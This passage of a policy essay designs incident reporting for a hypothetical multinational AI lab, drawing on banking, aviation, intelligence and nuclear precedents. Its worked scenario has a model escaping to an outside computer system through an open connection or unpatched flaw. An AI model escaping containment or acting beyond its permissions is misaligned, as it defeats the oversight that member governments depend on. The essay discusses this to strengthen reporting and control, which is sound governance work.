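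Such clauses can catch innocent conduct. The US tax authority used the structuring law to seize money from small businesses that had earned it legally but often deposited less than $10,000 at a time. Congress restricted these seizures in 2019. A joint lab's clause would do less damage because it leads only to a report. Its main weakness is that staff could describe related runs as separate projects. The lab should therefore give auditors a complete list of runs, including the model each one started from, so they can add up the runs themselves.

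### Not looking

As Arnold and Llerena warned, making a duty depend on a risk assessment gives a company a reason to do fewer or weaker assessments. Leaving out one necessary measurement can have the same effect as skipping the test. EcoHealth's third annual report charted the hybrid viruses' growth but left out the parent strain, so a reader could not tell whether any hybrid had exceeded the limit.

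The missing figures probably existed when EcoHealth filed its report. In a paper by the Wuhan researchers, which a journal had received two months earlier, House Oversight Democrats found an almost identical chart that included the parent strain. The paper showed that the hybrids had stayed within the limit. The omission therefore did not conceal a breach, but it meant that EcoHealth was not checking its compliance in the report meant to demonstrate it.

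Compulsory minimum testing would prevent staff from keeping an event from the council by skipping a test. The lab's rules would list the tests required for every model, what each score should be compared with, how many attempts the model gets and when results are due. If a required result or comparison were missing on the due date, the lab would have to report the gap as if the model had exceeded the threshold.

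The notice of a missing result should go out automatically. NIH had a rule for following up on late reports, but nobody applied it to EcoHealth for almost two years. Even with automatic notices, staff could meet the minimum with little effort, for example by giving a model poor tools and recording a low score. The classifier should therefore be able to order extra tests and repeat some of the lab's own.

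### Moving the line

AI companies write their own safety thresholds and can change a threshold as a model approaches it. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that implied a pause if the company could not show that a model was safe. By 2025 the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

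In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its next security level so that the level no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that level. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if the required safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection.

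Companies sometimes tighten their frameworks too. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. Companies wrote the early thresholds with little evidence, so some needed correcting. But when a company changes a threshold shortly before a model reaches it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company has learned something or wants an exemption.

In a joint lab, only the council should be able to change a definition, and the change should apply only to later events, as with a correction to a filing. If a model measured 55 hours on Monday, when the threshold was 53, the lab would have to report it even if the council raised the threshold to 60 on Tuesday. This rule would not help if a filing was too broad from the start.

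The council might take months to update an outdated definition. In the meantime, management could be allowed to add triggers or lower thresholds, but not to remove triggers or raise thresholds. Governments may also want a weaker rule. Under MacAskill's plan, for example, the United States could decide most questions alone, and it might prefer that other members heard less. Narrowing a trigger should therefore require a larger majority than widening one.

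The EcoHealth grant shows that the body in charge of a definition can also drop it by accident. In May 2017, NIH mistakenly left the condition out of the notice for the grant year ending in May 2018, and researchers ran at least one of the disputed experiments during that year. The Department of Health and Human Services maintains that the condition still applied, but EcoHealth argued that the notice did not tell it to "immediately notify" anyone. Triggers in a joint lab should stay in force until the council votes to end them, so that nobody has to copy them into each year's plan.

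### A direct channel for staff

If the director and the classifier both decide against a report, a tester who disagrees needs another way to reach the council. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a protected dissent channel like the Differing Professional Opinions process at the US nuclear regulator. A three-person panel, ideally made up of subject experts outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the concern, and the employee can appeal the result. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let a surrogate present the case so the employee can remain anonymous.

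This process is meant to resolve a disagreement, which takes time. A joint lab should send a short notice to the council as soon as an employee uses the channel, and let the panel do its review afterwards. Otherwise management could use the unfinished review as a reason to delay the notice.

Evidence from aviation supports making it easier for junior staff to speak up. Hastings-Woodhouse cites simulations and real accidents that were often caused by communication failures, especially from junior crew to their superiors. Airlines responded by training junior crew to be more assertive. But aircrew usually face an immediate danger together, whereas an AI tester may worry about something that would not cause harm for years.

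Fear of retaliation has often deterred government employees from using dissent channels, and some have suffered it even though most agencies forbid it. Anonymity would do little to protect staff at a joint lab if only three people had seen a result. The channel should also be open to contractors. In the EcoHealth case, the first people to see the virus data worked for a partner on another continent, and Daszak testified that he expected them to alert his organisation to unexpected growth.

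### Estimating what the log leaves out

A log of decisions not to report would let auditors check management's judgement later. Two of the EcoHealth disputes show the value of such records. NIH's system recorded that EcoHealth had opened it on 72 days during the two years in question and had never been locked out, which undermined the group's explanation. Nobody could settle the argument about the two experiments, because the notebooks stayed in Wuhan. A joint lab's log should therefore record entries automatically where possible, prevent staff from editing them and keep a copy outside management's control.

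Auditors can check a random sample of the log instead of reading every entry. Suppose the log contains 400 decisions not to report, and auditors find that 3 in a random sample of 60 were wrong. That is 5%, which suggests about 20 wrong decisions in the whole log. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 56, so the council should ask for a larger sample before drawing firm conclusions.

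Sampling the log cannot reveal events that nobody entered in it. For those, the council could use the capture-recapture method described earlier for resident observers. An independent team would search the lab's raw records without seeing the log, and the council would compare the two lists. Suppose staff logged 40 important events, reviewers found 30, and 20 appear on both lists:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

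The reviewers found half of the logged events, so the 30 events they found imply a total of about 60. The two lists together contain 50 different events, so about ten are on neither list.

As before, this assumes that the two teams find events independently. If both tend to miss the subtle ones, the estimate is too low, sometimes by a lot. Suppose there were 100 events, of which 40 were obvious and 60 subtle. Staff logged 32 of the obvious ones and eight of the subtle ones, while reviewers found 24 and six. If the teams worked independently within each group, about 19 obvious events and one subtle event would appear on both lists. The formula would still give a total of 60, which implies that ten events were missing from both lists, when the true number was 50.

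The estimate can also be too high. The lists would overlap less if reviewers concentrated on parts of the lab that staff had neglected, or if the two teams described the same event so differently that nobody matched the entries. With 15 matches instead of 20, the estimate would rise to 80.

The council could check the estimate by planting invented events in the records, some obvious and some subtle, without telling either team which events were invented. If staff logged nine of ten obvious events but only two of ten subtle ones, the simple formula was probably too optimistic. The council would also learn which kinds of event its definitions and tests missed.

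## Do penalties or legal protection produce better reports?

Suppose the model in the invented week reached an outside computer system because an engineer left a network connection open by mistake. The engineer is probably the first to realise what happened and the one with the most to lose by admitting it. The council could threaten to punish the engineer for staying silent, or promise not to punish a mistake that the engineer reports promptly. Its choice affects how honestly staff report and whether governments can find the important reports among the rest.

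### The case for penalties

Supporters of penalties start from the director's incentives. Suppose a report would delay the next training run by two months, which the director counts as a loss of $40 million, and auditors find one in ten of the events that management hides. The penalty would have to exceed $400 million for hiding an event to have a higher expected cost than reporting it. If auditors found eight in ten, a penalty just above $50 million would be enough. Better auditing therefore lets a council deter concealment with much smaller penalties.

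A penalty also helps employees who want to report. A head of safety can tell a reluctant director that they would both lose their jobs if they stayed silent, which is more persuasive than saying governments would like to know. Reporting is poor where the pressure is weaker. Managers of listed companies tend to delay bad news even though shareholders can sue them, and the US health department suspended EcoHealth Alliance more than four years after its last annual report was due.

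A penalty for failing to report has no effect if the definition of a reportable incident leaves out the event. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

### How fines can make reports useless

Penalties can also produce too many reports. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models a bank that must tell the government about possible money laundering. A law and economics journal published the final article in 2011. The model works as follows:

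1. The bank pays to monitor a transfer and gets a signal, high or low, of how suspicious it is.
2. The bank decides whether to send a report, which costs it some staff time. The report is too short to convey how suspicious the bank is.
3. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government proves laundering in a transfer that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. The bank pays no fine for reporting an innocent transfer.

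Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 50 are laundering, and has a signal that is right 90% of the time. The signal is high for 45 of the 50 laundering transfers and for 95 of the 950 innocent ones. If the bank reports only transfers with a high signal, the government receives 140 reports, 32% of which concern laundering. The 860 unreported transfers include only five laundering cases.

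The bank will report a low-signal transfer as well if:

chance of laundering × chance that the government proves it × fine > cost of a report

Suppose a report costs $100 and the government has a 1% chance of proving laundering in an unreported transfer. The chance of laundering is 5 in 860 for the transfers a selective bank leaves unreported, so the bank starts to report everything once the fine exceeds about $1.7 million. Reports then no longer show which transfers are suspicious, because every transfer has one. The government also investigates each report less thoroughly, since only 5% of them concern laundering. With these figures, it would prove about 25 of the 50 cases when the bank is selective, and about four when the bank reports either everything or nothing.

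Very low fines fail too, because the bank saves money by not monitoring at all. If monitoring costs $10 per transfer, the fine must be at least about $53,000. A council choosing a penalty for its lab would have to find a similar middle range without knowing most of these numbers.

The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates serious crimes harder and is more likely to find a case the bank missed, so the bank's expected penalty rises even if the fine stays the same. A council that doubled its audits after a frightening incident should therefore consider reducing the penalty for honest mistakes, although it would probably want to raise it.

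Takáts suggests lower fines, a temporary "safe harbor" for banks with good reporting records, and a fee for each report. A fee would be a bad idea for a safety lab, where losing one true warning could do more harm than reading many false ones. Two of the model's assumptions also need not hold for a joint lab. The lab can include in each report the sender's estimate of how likely the event is to be serious, so that governments can rank the reports. It can also log what staff knew when they decided, which nobody in the model can reconstruct later.

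### Bank reports in the United States and Italy

American data loosely fit the model. Total fines and restitutions for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency that collects the reports, imposed fines for failing to report of $0.1 million in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions rose until 1999 and then fell, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level.

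FinCEN complained that institutions were filing more reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". This supports the model's explanation for why banks file, but the evidence for a link to prosecutions is weaker. Prosecutions peaked two years before the Patriot Act increased the pressure on banks, and investigators' priorities could have changed for other reasons. Takáts calls the evidence "scattered" and offers the remedies as suggestions for debate.

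By contrast, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This may be because inspectors can criticise banks for useless reports as well as missing ones, whereas the fines in Takáts's model punish only failure to report. For a joint lab, this favours regular inspections of how staff decide what to report, rather than a large fine for each missed event.

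### What pilots gain by reporting

US aviation protects people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics have been able to report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system because the agency cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences, pays for the system but receives reports only after NASA has removed the names.

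A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, for example from radar, it can still record it. But under FAA policy it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
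- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it

The system has received more than two million reports, and in recent years about 100,000 a year. People clearly use it, but we can't tell from these numbers whether they report most of their mistakes. Some pilots file whenever they suspect the FAA noticed something, so protection can encourage defensive reports, as fines do. NASA copes by having analysts read the reports and send alerts about the hazards that seem most pressing.

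The protection does not replace compulsory notification. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, of any accident and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight.

A joint lab could divide events in the same way. The engineer who left the connection open would escape punishment by reporting it. The deadline would be 24 hours instead of ten days, because the owner of the outside system may need to act quickly. The lab would still have to notify governments of the incident. The managers who moved the safety review would get no protection, because they did it deliberately.

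NASA's other safeguard, anonymity, would be harder to copy. An independent office could receive the lab's reports, but it could not spend days removing details when governments need to know which model and system are involved. It could withhold the engineer's name, but colleagues might guess it anyway, so the promise not to punish would matter more than anonymity.

### Learning and accountability in separate systems

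*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare. Reports can help an industry learn from accidents or help a regulator hold someone responsible for them. Few systems do both well, because the two aims often require opposite designs. For example, people will stop reporting voluntarily if their reports go straight to an agency that imposes fines. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments with both aims may need separate systems.

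Each system's designers also have to decide who reports to whom, which kinds of incident count, whether to include near misses, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity and what the recipient does next. A joint lab could have a compulsory channel to governments for listed events and a protected channel for everything else. Before writing a report, staff would need to know which channel they were using and what protection it gave.

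Several reporting channels can also catch more incidents than a single channel. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7%. At an AI lab, a contractor who built a test and a security analyst who watched the network might each know only part of what happened.

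The recipient's response can matter as much as the report itself. OpenAI notified European authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. Protecting people who report is hard to justify if nobody uses what they disclosed to prevent the next incident. The council should therefore name an investigator in advance and let that person question protected staff about the facts without passing their answers to anyone who decides on discipline.

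### From threats to protection in Washington

The US government moved from threats towards protection in about five weeks. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents and quickly remedy any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but specified no penalty. Merken and Scarcella had reported in September that no single federal law was aimed at developers of highly capable AI.

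At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon technology official, in charge of designing a way for labs to report incidents, as Hoefer recounts. It also set up one subcommittee on incident reporting and another on law enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Wei and Heim's analysis suggests that companies will want to know how much the reporting subcommittee shares with the law enforcement subcommittee.

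On 12 November, task force officials recommended that agencies limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents. They argued that existing standards for taking action over cyber incidents might discourage companies from sharing information. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) relies on one unnamed official for this account.

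Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) says officials discussed how to get a different group, providers of critical infrastructure, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A bank that suffers an attack has a much stronger claim to protection than a developer whose model carried one out. EconoTimes says the officials discussed possible approaches but created no new rule or legal protection.

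Agencies that follow the advice can hold back only their own enforcement, so companies might still face private lawsuits or state regulators. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers firmer protection because it limits liability by statute, but it covers only certain monitoring and sharing of cyber threat information and is due to expire on 11 December 2026. It would probably not have covered the false police tip, which did not involve a cyber threat.

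A 12-month promise may also leave a company that finds an incident in the eleventh month unsure whether the protection will last until investigators finish. A joint lab should tie protection to the date of the report, so that a later council cannot withdraw it from someone who has already come forward.

### Ten serious events among 10,000

Suppose a joint lab logs 10,000 unusual events in a year and ten of them are serious. If a filter catches 95% of the serious events and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the lab will send governments about 209 reports, of which fewer than ten, or under 5%, concern serious events. This estimate is optimistic, since WHO's four questions raised false alarms far more often than this filter.

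Now suppose that a new penalty frightens staff into flagging 20% of the harmless events, and that they catch 99% of the serious ones. Governments receive about 2,000 reports. If the council's staff can examine only 200 a year and pick them at random, they will examine about one serious event. With the original filter they would have examined about nine, even though that filter missed more serious events.

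Sorting reports into tiers reduces the load without discarding any of them. In the table, we assume that the lab applies a stricter check to the 209 flagged events, and that this check picks out 85% of the serious ones and 6% of the rest.

| Tier | Contents | Events a year | Serious events among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | Flagged events that pass the stricter check | 20 | 8.1 |
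| Weekly list | One line on every other flagged event | 189 | 1.4 |
| Quarterly summary | Counts of unflagged events by type | 9,791 | 0.5 |

About 40% of the immediate notices now concern serious events. If each notice takes the council's staff eight hours, each line on the weekly list 15 minutes and each quarterly summary a day, the total is about 240 hours a year, compared with about 1,670 if all 209 flagged events were treated as urgent. The drawback is that one or two serious events a year wait up to a week, and about one every two years is reported only as part of a count.

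Tiers also make honest reporting easier. A director who would resist sending an urgent notice to eight governments may accept a line on a weekly list of three or four items, where any government can ask for more detail. But management could put urgent events on the list to avoid attention, so events such as the theft of a model should always go in the top tier.

Another way to limit volume is to define fewer events as reportable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, favours a narrow definition at first. It also recommends that lawmakers be able to revise thresholds and, if necessary, replace the metric they are based on. A new agency that expects reports from a whole industry needs time to learn which ones are useful, and a narrow definition keeps it from receiving too many in the meantime.

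However, a narrow definition gives the agency little evidence about the events it excludes, as the Hugging Face case showed in California. A joint lab's council receives reports from only one lab and can sort through them. It could therefore define urgent events narrowly, require a much wider range of events on the weekly list, and use that list to decide which definitions to change.

### Sanctions inside a joint lab

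A council may not be able to rely on fines or prosecution. If the founding treaty grants the lab immunity, national courts may have no power over it or over what its staff do in their official roles. The council could fine the lab under its own rules, but the money would come from the governments that fund it.

Dismissal punishes the person responsible, but staff of international organisations can usually appeal to an administrative tribunal, which takes time, and a powerful member may defend a director of its own nationality. The founding agreement could let the council suspend someone on full pay while a case continues, and require it to waive immunity for anyone who destroys records or deliberately deceives the council. The 1946 convention on the United Nations' immunities is a precedent. It obliges the Secretary-General to waive an official's immunity when the immunity would impede justice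 and waiving it would not harm the organisation.

Withholding money is quicker but less precise. A general budget cut could make the lab lose the safety staff who find incidents, and a member that wanted to pay less could use a late report as an excuse. Holding back only the money for the next training run until management supplied the missing information would be safer.

The best first response to a missed report is probably to suspend management's power to start training runs or change approved plans until auditors have examined the records. The council could do this within a day, without proving anyone's motive, and could easily reverse it. Because governments may need to stop dangerous work, they cannot promise that an alarming report will have no consequences, but they can promise that hiding the event would have worse consequences for management.

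A rule combining protection with these sanctions might read:

> The lab may not punish an employee for an unintended mistake that the employee reports within 24 hours of discovering it. An honest decision that an event is not reportable carries no penalty, even if it turns out to be wrong, as long as the reasons are on file. Hiding an event, altering records or retaliating against someone who reports is grounds for dismissal. If management fails to report a listed event on time, it may not start a training run until auditors have examined the records.

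Because the rule does not punish honest errors, staff who face a difficult judgement would have less reason to report everything. The rule treats listed events more strictly because they require little judgement. The exception for honest decisions is the weak point, since a director could write a plausible reason for every decision not to report. If auditors of the log found that nearly all the mistakes were failures to report, the council could give the decisions to someone else.

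## Which member governments should be told, and how much

The rules drafted so far would send the same report to all eight members of the hypothetical lab. That could be dangerous after a model has reached an outside computer system. If the model got out through an unpatched software flaw, a full report would explain how to exploit that flaw.

### The risks of telling everyone

The more people read a report, the more likely it is to leak. If each reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 8% with eight readers, 21% with 24 and 87% with 200.

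A government can also misuse a report that it keeps secret. If it learns that a new training method has doubled a model's time horizon, it could pass the method to its own companies. Other members might do the same for fear of falling behind, so the lab's report could start a race. If spies steal a model's weights, one of the eight members may have sent the spies, and a full report to every member could reveal to the thief what investigators know.

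These arguments support withholding details more than they support keeping a member unaware of the event. A government does not need working attack code to decide whether to call an emergency meeting. News of the event alone can still do some harm, because a member that learns an ability is possible may try harder to build it. But a member voting on the next training run needs to know that the ability is possible.

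### The risks of telling only some

A government that hears first can protect its own systems, prepare for a council vote or give its companies a head start. If the others learn of this, perhaps from a resident observer, they will have reason to suspect the lab is keeping something from them the next time it is silent. They may also hold back money or information of their own.

Selective notice caused this kind of resentment after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. In a letter, the Office of Senator Bennet (2026) asked why President Trump had, by his own account, consulted oil companies "before and after" the operation but not Congress. The administration had said that Congress might leak the plan, which is harder to accept as a reason if it told private companies first.

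The lab can limit leaks by restricting the number of readers in each government instead of the number of governments it tells. If three officials in each of the eight governments read a notification, it has 24 readers, and one large government could easily have that many on a single distribution list.

### How US law limits notice to eight legislators

US intelligence law has a detailed system for telling some overseers more than others. It requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees of the Senate and House "fully and currently informed". For covert actions, which are attempts to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* sets out these rules:

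1. The president normally reports an approved action to both committees before it begins.
2. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may instead tell eight legislators, known as the Gang of Eight. They are the two party leaders in each house and the senior member from each party on each committee. The president may add other congressional leaders.
3. The president must give written reasons for the restriction. The other committee members must learn that a restricted notice exists and receive a general description of it.
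4. Within 180 days, the president must either give every committee member access or send the eight legislators new reasons for the restriction.
5. A president who gives no advance notice at all must later inform both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why.

The president must also record who received each notice and on what date. A joint lab should keep the same kind of record so that members can check whether anyone was notified before them.

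Congress created the restricted notice in 1980, after President Carter told neither committee in advance about a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* recounts that Senator Birch Bayh suggested telling a smaller group so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". This is a practical argument for restriction, since an executive may withhold notice entirely if the only option is to inform the full group.

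### What went wrong with restricted notice

The eight legislators cannot veto a covert action. Supporters of the system say they can raise concerns with the president and use Congress's control of spending. Critics reply that the legislators cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. To cut off the money, they would have to persuade people who know little about the operation.

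In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a similarly restricted briefing on a programme to monitor some international calls and emails without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" it, according to CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*. He also complained that he could not consult staff or counsel on his own, in a passage published by Media Matters (2006). After Rockefeller released the letter, the committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, told reporters that he could not remember Rockefeller objecting at their joint briefings and that Rockefeller had often supported the programme, as The Washington Times (2005) reported. A joint lab that sends secret details to one official per member could face the same dispute over whether a government had agreed to something its official did not understand.

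Another problem is that the president, whom the committees are supposed to oversee, decides when to restrict notice. The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight legislators to decide when the full committees should be told, but by 2013 the committees' published rules did not appear to include a procedure for this, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2009 the House committee voted to let the committees set the rules for restricted notices, and the White House threatened a veto. Congress kept the president's power but added the requirement for written reasons and the 180-day review. The law does not limit how many times a president can renew a restriction.

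Officials also restrict some briefings by custom. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) describes oral briefings for only four committee leaders on other sensitive intelligence work. Neither the statute nor the committees' rules mention this practice.

Vague deadlines have caused arguments as well. Congress generally takes "timely fashion" to mean two days, but past presidents have waited longer, according to the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?*

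Recent military operations show that notifying Congress still depends heavily on the administration's choice. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended telling no legislators before the Maduro raid by saying that advance notice "endangers the mission", according to Scripps News' *Democrats slam Trump for not notifying Congress before Maduro raid* (2026). The law professor Michael Glennon told Jacobson (2026), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that the raid did not meet the legal definition of a covert action. If so, the administration could not rely on the exceptions in the covert-action law.

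Accounts differ on whom the US administration notified of its strikes on Iran in June 2025. Jacobson writes that it told Republicans but not Democrats, while the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026) reports that the Gang of Eight received no notice. Before further strikes in February 2026, Rubio tried to call all eight members but reached only seven.

Unlike Congress, a joint lab's members are separate states with no shared secrecy law or common executive. They may also be able to vote on the next training run or have access to a kill switch, while Congress has no comparable powers over covert action. Late notice would harm them more, because they could have used those powers if told in time.

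### What states must tell each other about nuclear accidents

Governments adopted a convention on nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It sorts recipients by who might suffer harm. Under the Centre for International Law's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986):

- The state responsible for the facility must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and every state that the accident has physically affected or may affect. The notice gives the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location.
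- The state must then "promptly" send them the details it has, such as the likely cause, the radioactive material released, monitoring results and protective measures. It must also send updates.
- The IAEA forwards the first notice to all the other parties and its own member states, and gives them the details on request.

The notifying state can provide details in confidence, which restricts how recipients may use them. Each party must also keep a contact point available at all times.

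The convention's weakness is its vague threshold. The duty to notify covers accidents whose effects may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", but the convention doesn't define a significant radiation level. It also requires notice "forthwith" without setting a deadline in hours. The state that a notice would embarrass most is therefore the first to judge whether to send one.

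The convention has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency, but joining it does not guarantee that a state will report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance not found in nature. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson et al., 2019) analysed about 1,100 air measurements and 200 deposit measurements, and concluded that a "sizeable, yet undeclared nuclear accident" must have caused the release, probably at a reprocessing plant in Russia's southern Urals and possibly at the Mayak complex.

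Russia is a party to the convention. Bellona (2017), an environmental group, reported that a senior official at the Mayak plant partly admitted in December 2017 that the material could have come from there, while the state nuclear company Rosatom continued to deny it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, no Russian nuclear facility had reported an incident when Masson and colleagues published their study.

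The 2017 case shows that a vague threshold can leave other governments to discover an accident for themselves. It does not prove that Russia broke the convention, because the quantities detected in several European countries were very small and Russia could argue that the release had no safety significance abroad. One case also cannot show how often states comply. Other governments detected the release because 176 stations in 29 countries were measuring the air, but no comparable network would detect an accident inside an AI lab. A joint lab's duty to notify should therefore fall on the lab itself, so that the host government cannot decide first whether an event matters to the others.

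### Sorting information by who can use it

Two proposals from 2024 would sort AI reports by what each recipient could do with them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only governments receive details of training runs and methods, while governments, other developers and independent experts all receive information about risks, incidents and safety measures. The paper acknowledges that these categories overlap, since a method for making a model safer may also reveal how the developer built it.

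They also said that a government body needs good information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence before it receives reports. A small member of a joint lab might lack the first two, and a strict rule would then exclude the government with the fewest other sources of information. The lab could instead let that member's officials read sensitive reports in a secure room and provide an independent expert to explain them.

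*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposes a US government coordinator. Developers and outside researchers would send it evidence of dangerous abilities, and it would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. If a model turned out to be good at hacking, for example, defenders could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before the public heard about the ability. Secrecy in this system gives defenders time to act, so it is no longer needed once they have acted.

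Both proposals drew on President Biden's now-defunct executive order. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since adopted part of the idea by signing an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. How they use it is unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute. The reporting route that the White House task force began to design in October 2026 could eventually fill the coordinator's role.

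AI companies have promised governments much less. The Future of Life Institute compared their commitments as they stood in November 2025:

| Company | Promise to notify governments |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | "We will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs more protection than the company's second safety level |
| Google DeepMind | "We aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety and sharing would help make AI safer |
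| OpenAI, Meta and xAI | None found |

Anthropic's 2025 promise was close to a fixed trigger, but it had no deadline and covered only one government, and Anthropic has since revised its safety policy. Google DeepMind's promise leaves the company to judge how serious the risk is, whether sharing would help and which authorities to tell. Neither promise would have guaranteed that all eight members of a joint lab would be told.

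A government that receives a report cannot always pass it on. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Even then, sharing is optional. The members of a joint lab should sign such an agreement before the lab opens, so they do not have to negotiate one during an emergency.

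### A two-stage notice

For the model that reached an outside system, the invented lab could separate the news from the dangerous details:

> The lab must send the same alert to all eight member governments simultaneously, within six hours after a monitor or an employee raises the event. Nobody may delay this alert. Within 72 hours after the event is raised, the lab must also send a technical report to three cleared officials from each member. Only the council's security officer, who works for no member government, may delay the report, and only if sending it would help an attacker. The officer must send all eight members written reasons for the delay. A delay lasts seven days, and the officer may renew it once. It ends early if the flaw is fixed or becomes public, if any three members vote to end it, or 48 hours before a council vote that the report could affect.

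The two notices would contain different details:

| Alert to all eight governments | Technical report to cleared officials |
|---|---|
| When the model reached the outside system | A full log of what the model did |
| The country where the system is, if known | The system's owner and address |
| Whether the connection is closed, and any known damage | The flaw or mistake that let the model out |
| Which tests the lab has stopped | Evidence of what the model was trying to do |
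| Steps members can take to protect their own systems | The lab's planned repairs and remaining doubts |

Working attack code would stay at the lab, where the cleared officials could inspect it. With the first alert, the government of the country where the outside system is located would also receive the system's address and the information needed to protect it. The nuclear convention gives affected states a similar priority. In the alert, the lab should tell the other seven governments that this one has received more information, and why.

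Suppose a monitor detects the connection at 2 a.m. on a Monday. All eight governments must have the alert by 8 a.m., and the technical report is due by 2 a.m. on Thursday. With both delays, the cleared officials would receive the report within 17 days of the monitor's warning. Under the American rule, a restriction can last 180 days before its first review.

The alert should be a single electronic message to contact points staffed day and night, each of which should confirm receipt. If an official telephoned the governments in turn and each call took ten minutes, the last of eight would hear 70 minutes after the first, and one might not answer at all.

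Each member's three officials should include a technical expert and a lawyer, and they should be free to consult one another and brief their head of government. Otherwise, like Rockefeller, they could be informed but unable to judge what they had heard.

Management could ask for a delay but, unlike a company under EU securities law, could not order one. The security officer has to see the technical report before deciding, so if a government delegate did this job, that delegate's country would learn the details first.

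Some of the other events would need less secrecy. A report that management wants to move the safety review contains nothing useful to an attacker, so every member should receive it in full before anyone acts on it. For the capability jump, all eight members should receive the score, the forecast and the uncertainty range, while details of the training method could go only to cleared officials.

The two-stage rule works least well when investigators suspect that a member was behind the event, because that member would still receive the alert and learn that the lab had noticed. The lab could leave out any evidence about who was responsible, and the security officer could delay the technical report for everyone, since delaying it only for the suspect would reveal the suspicion. Letting the lab leave a suspected member out of the first alert would protect some investigations, but it would also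 give management an excuse to keep any government uninformed.
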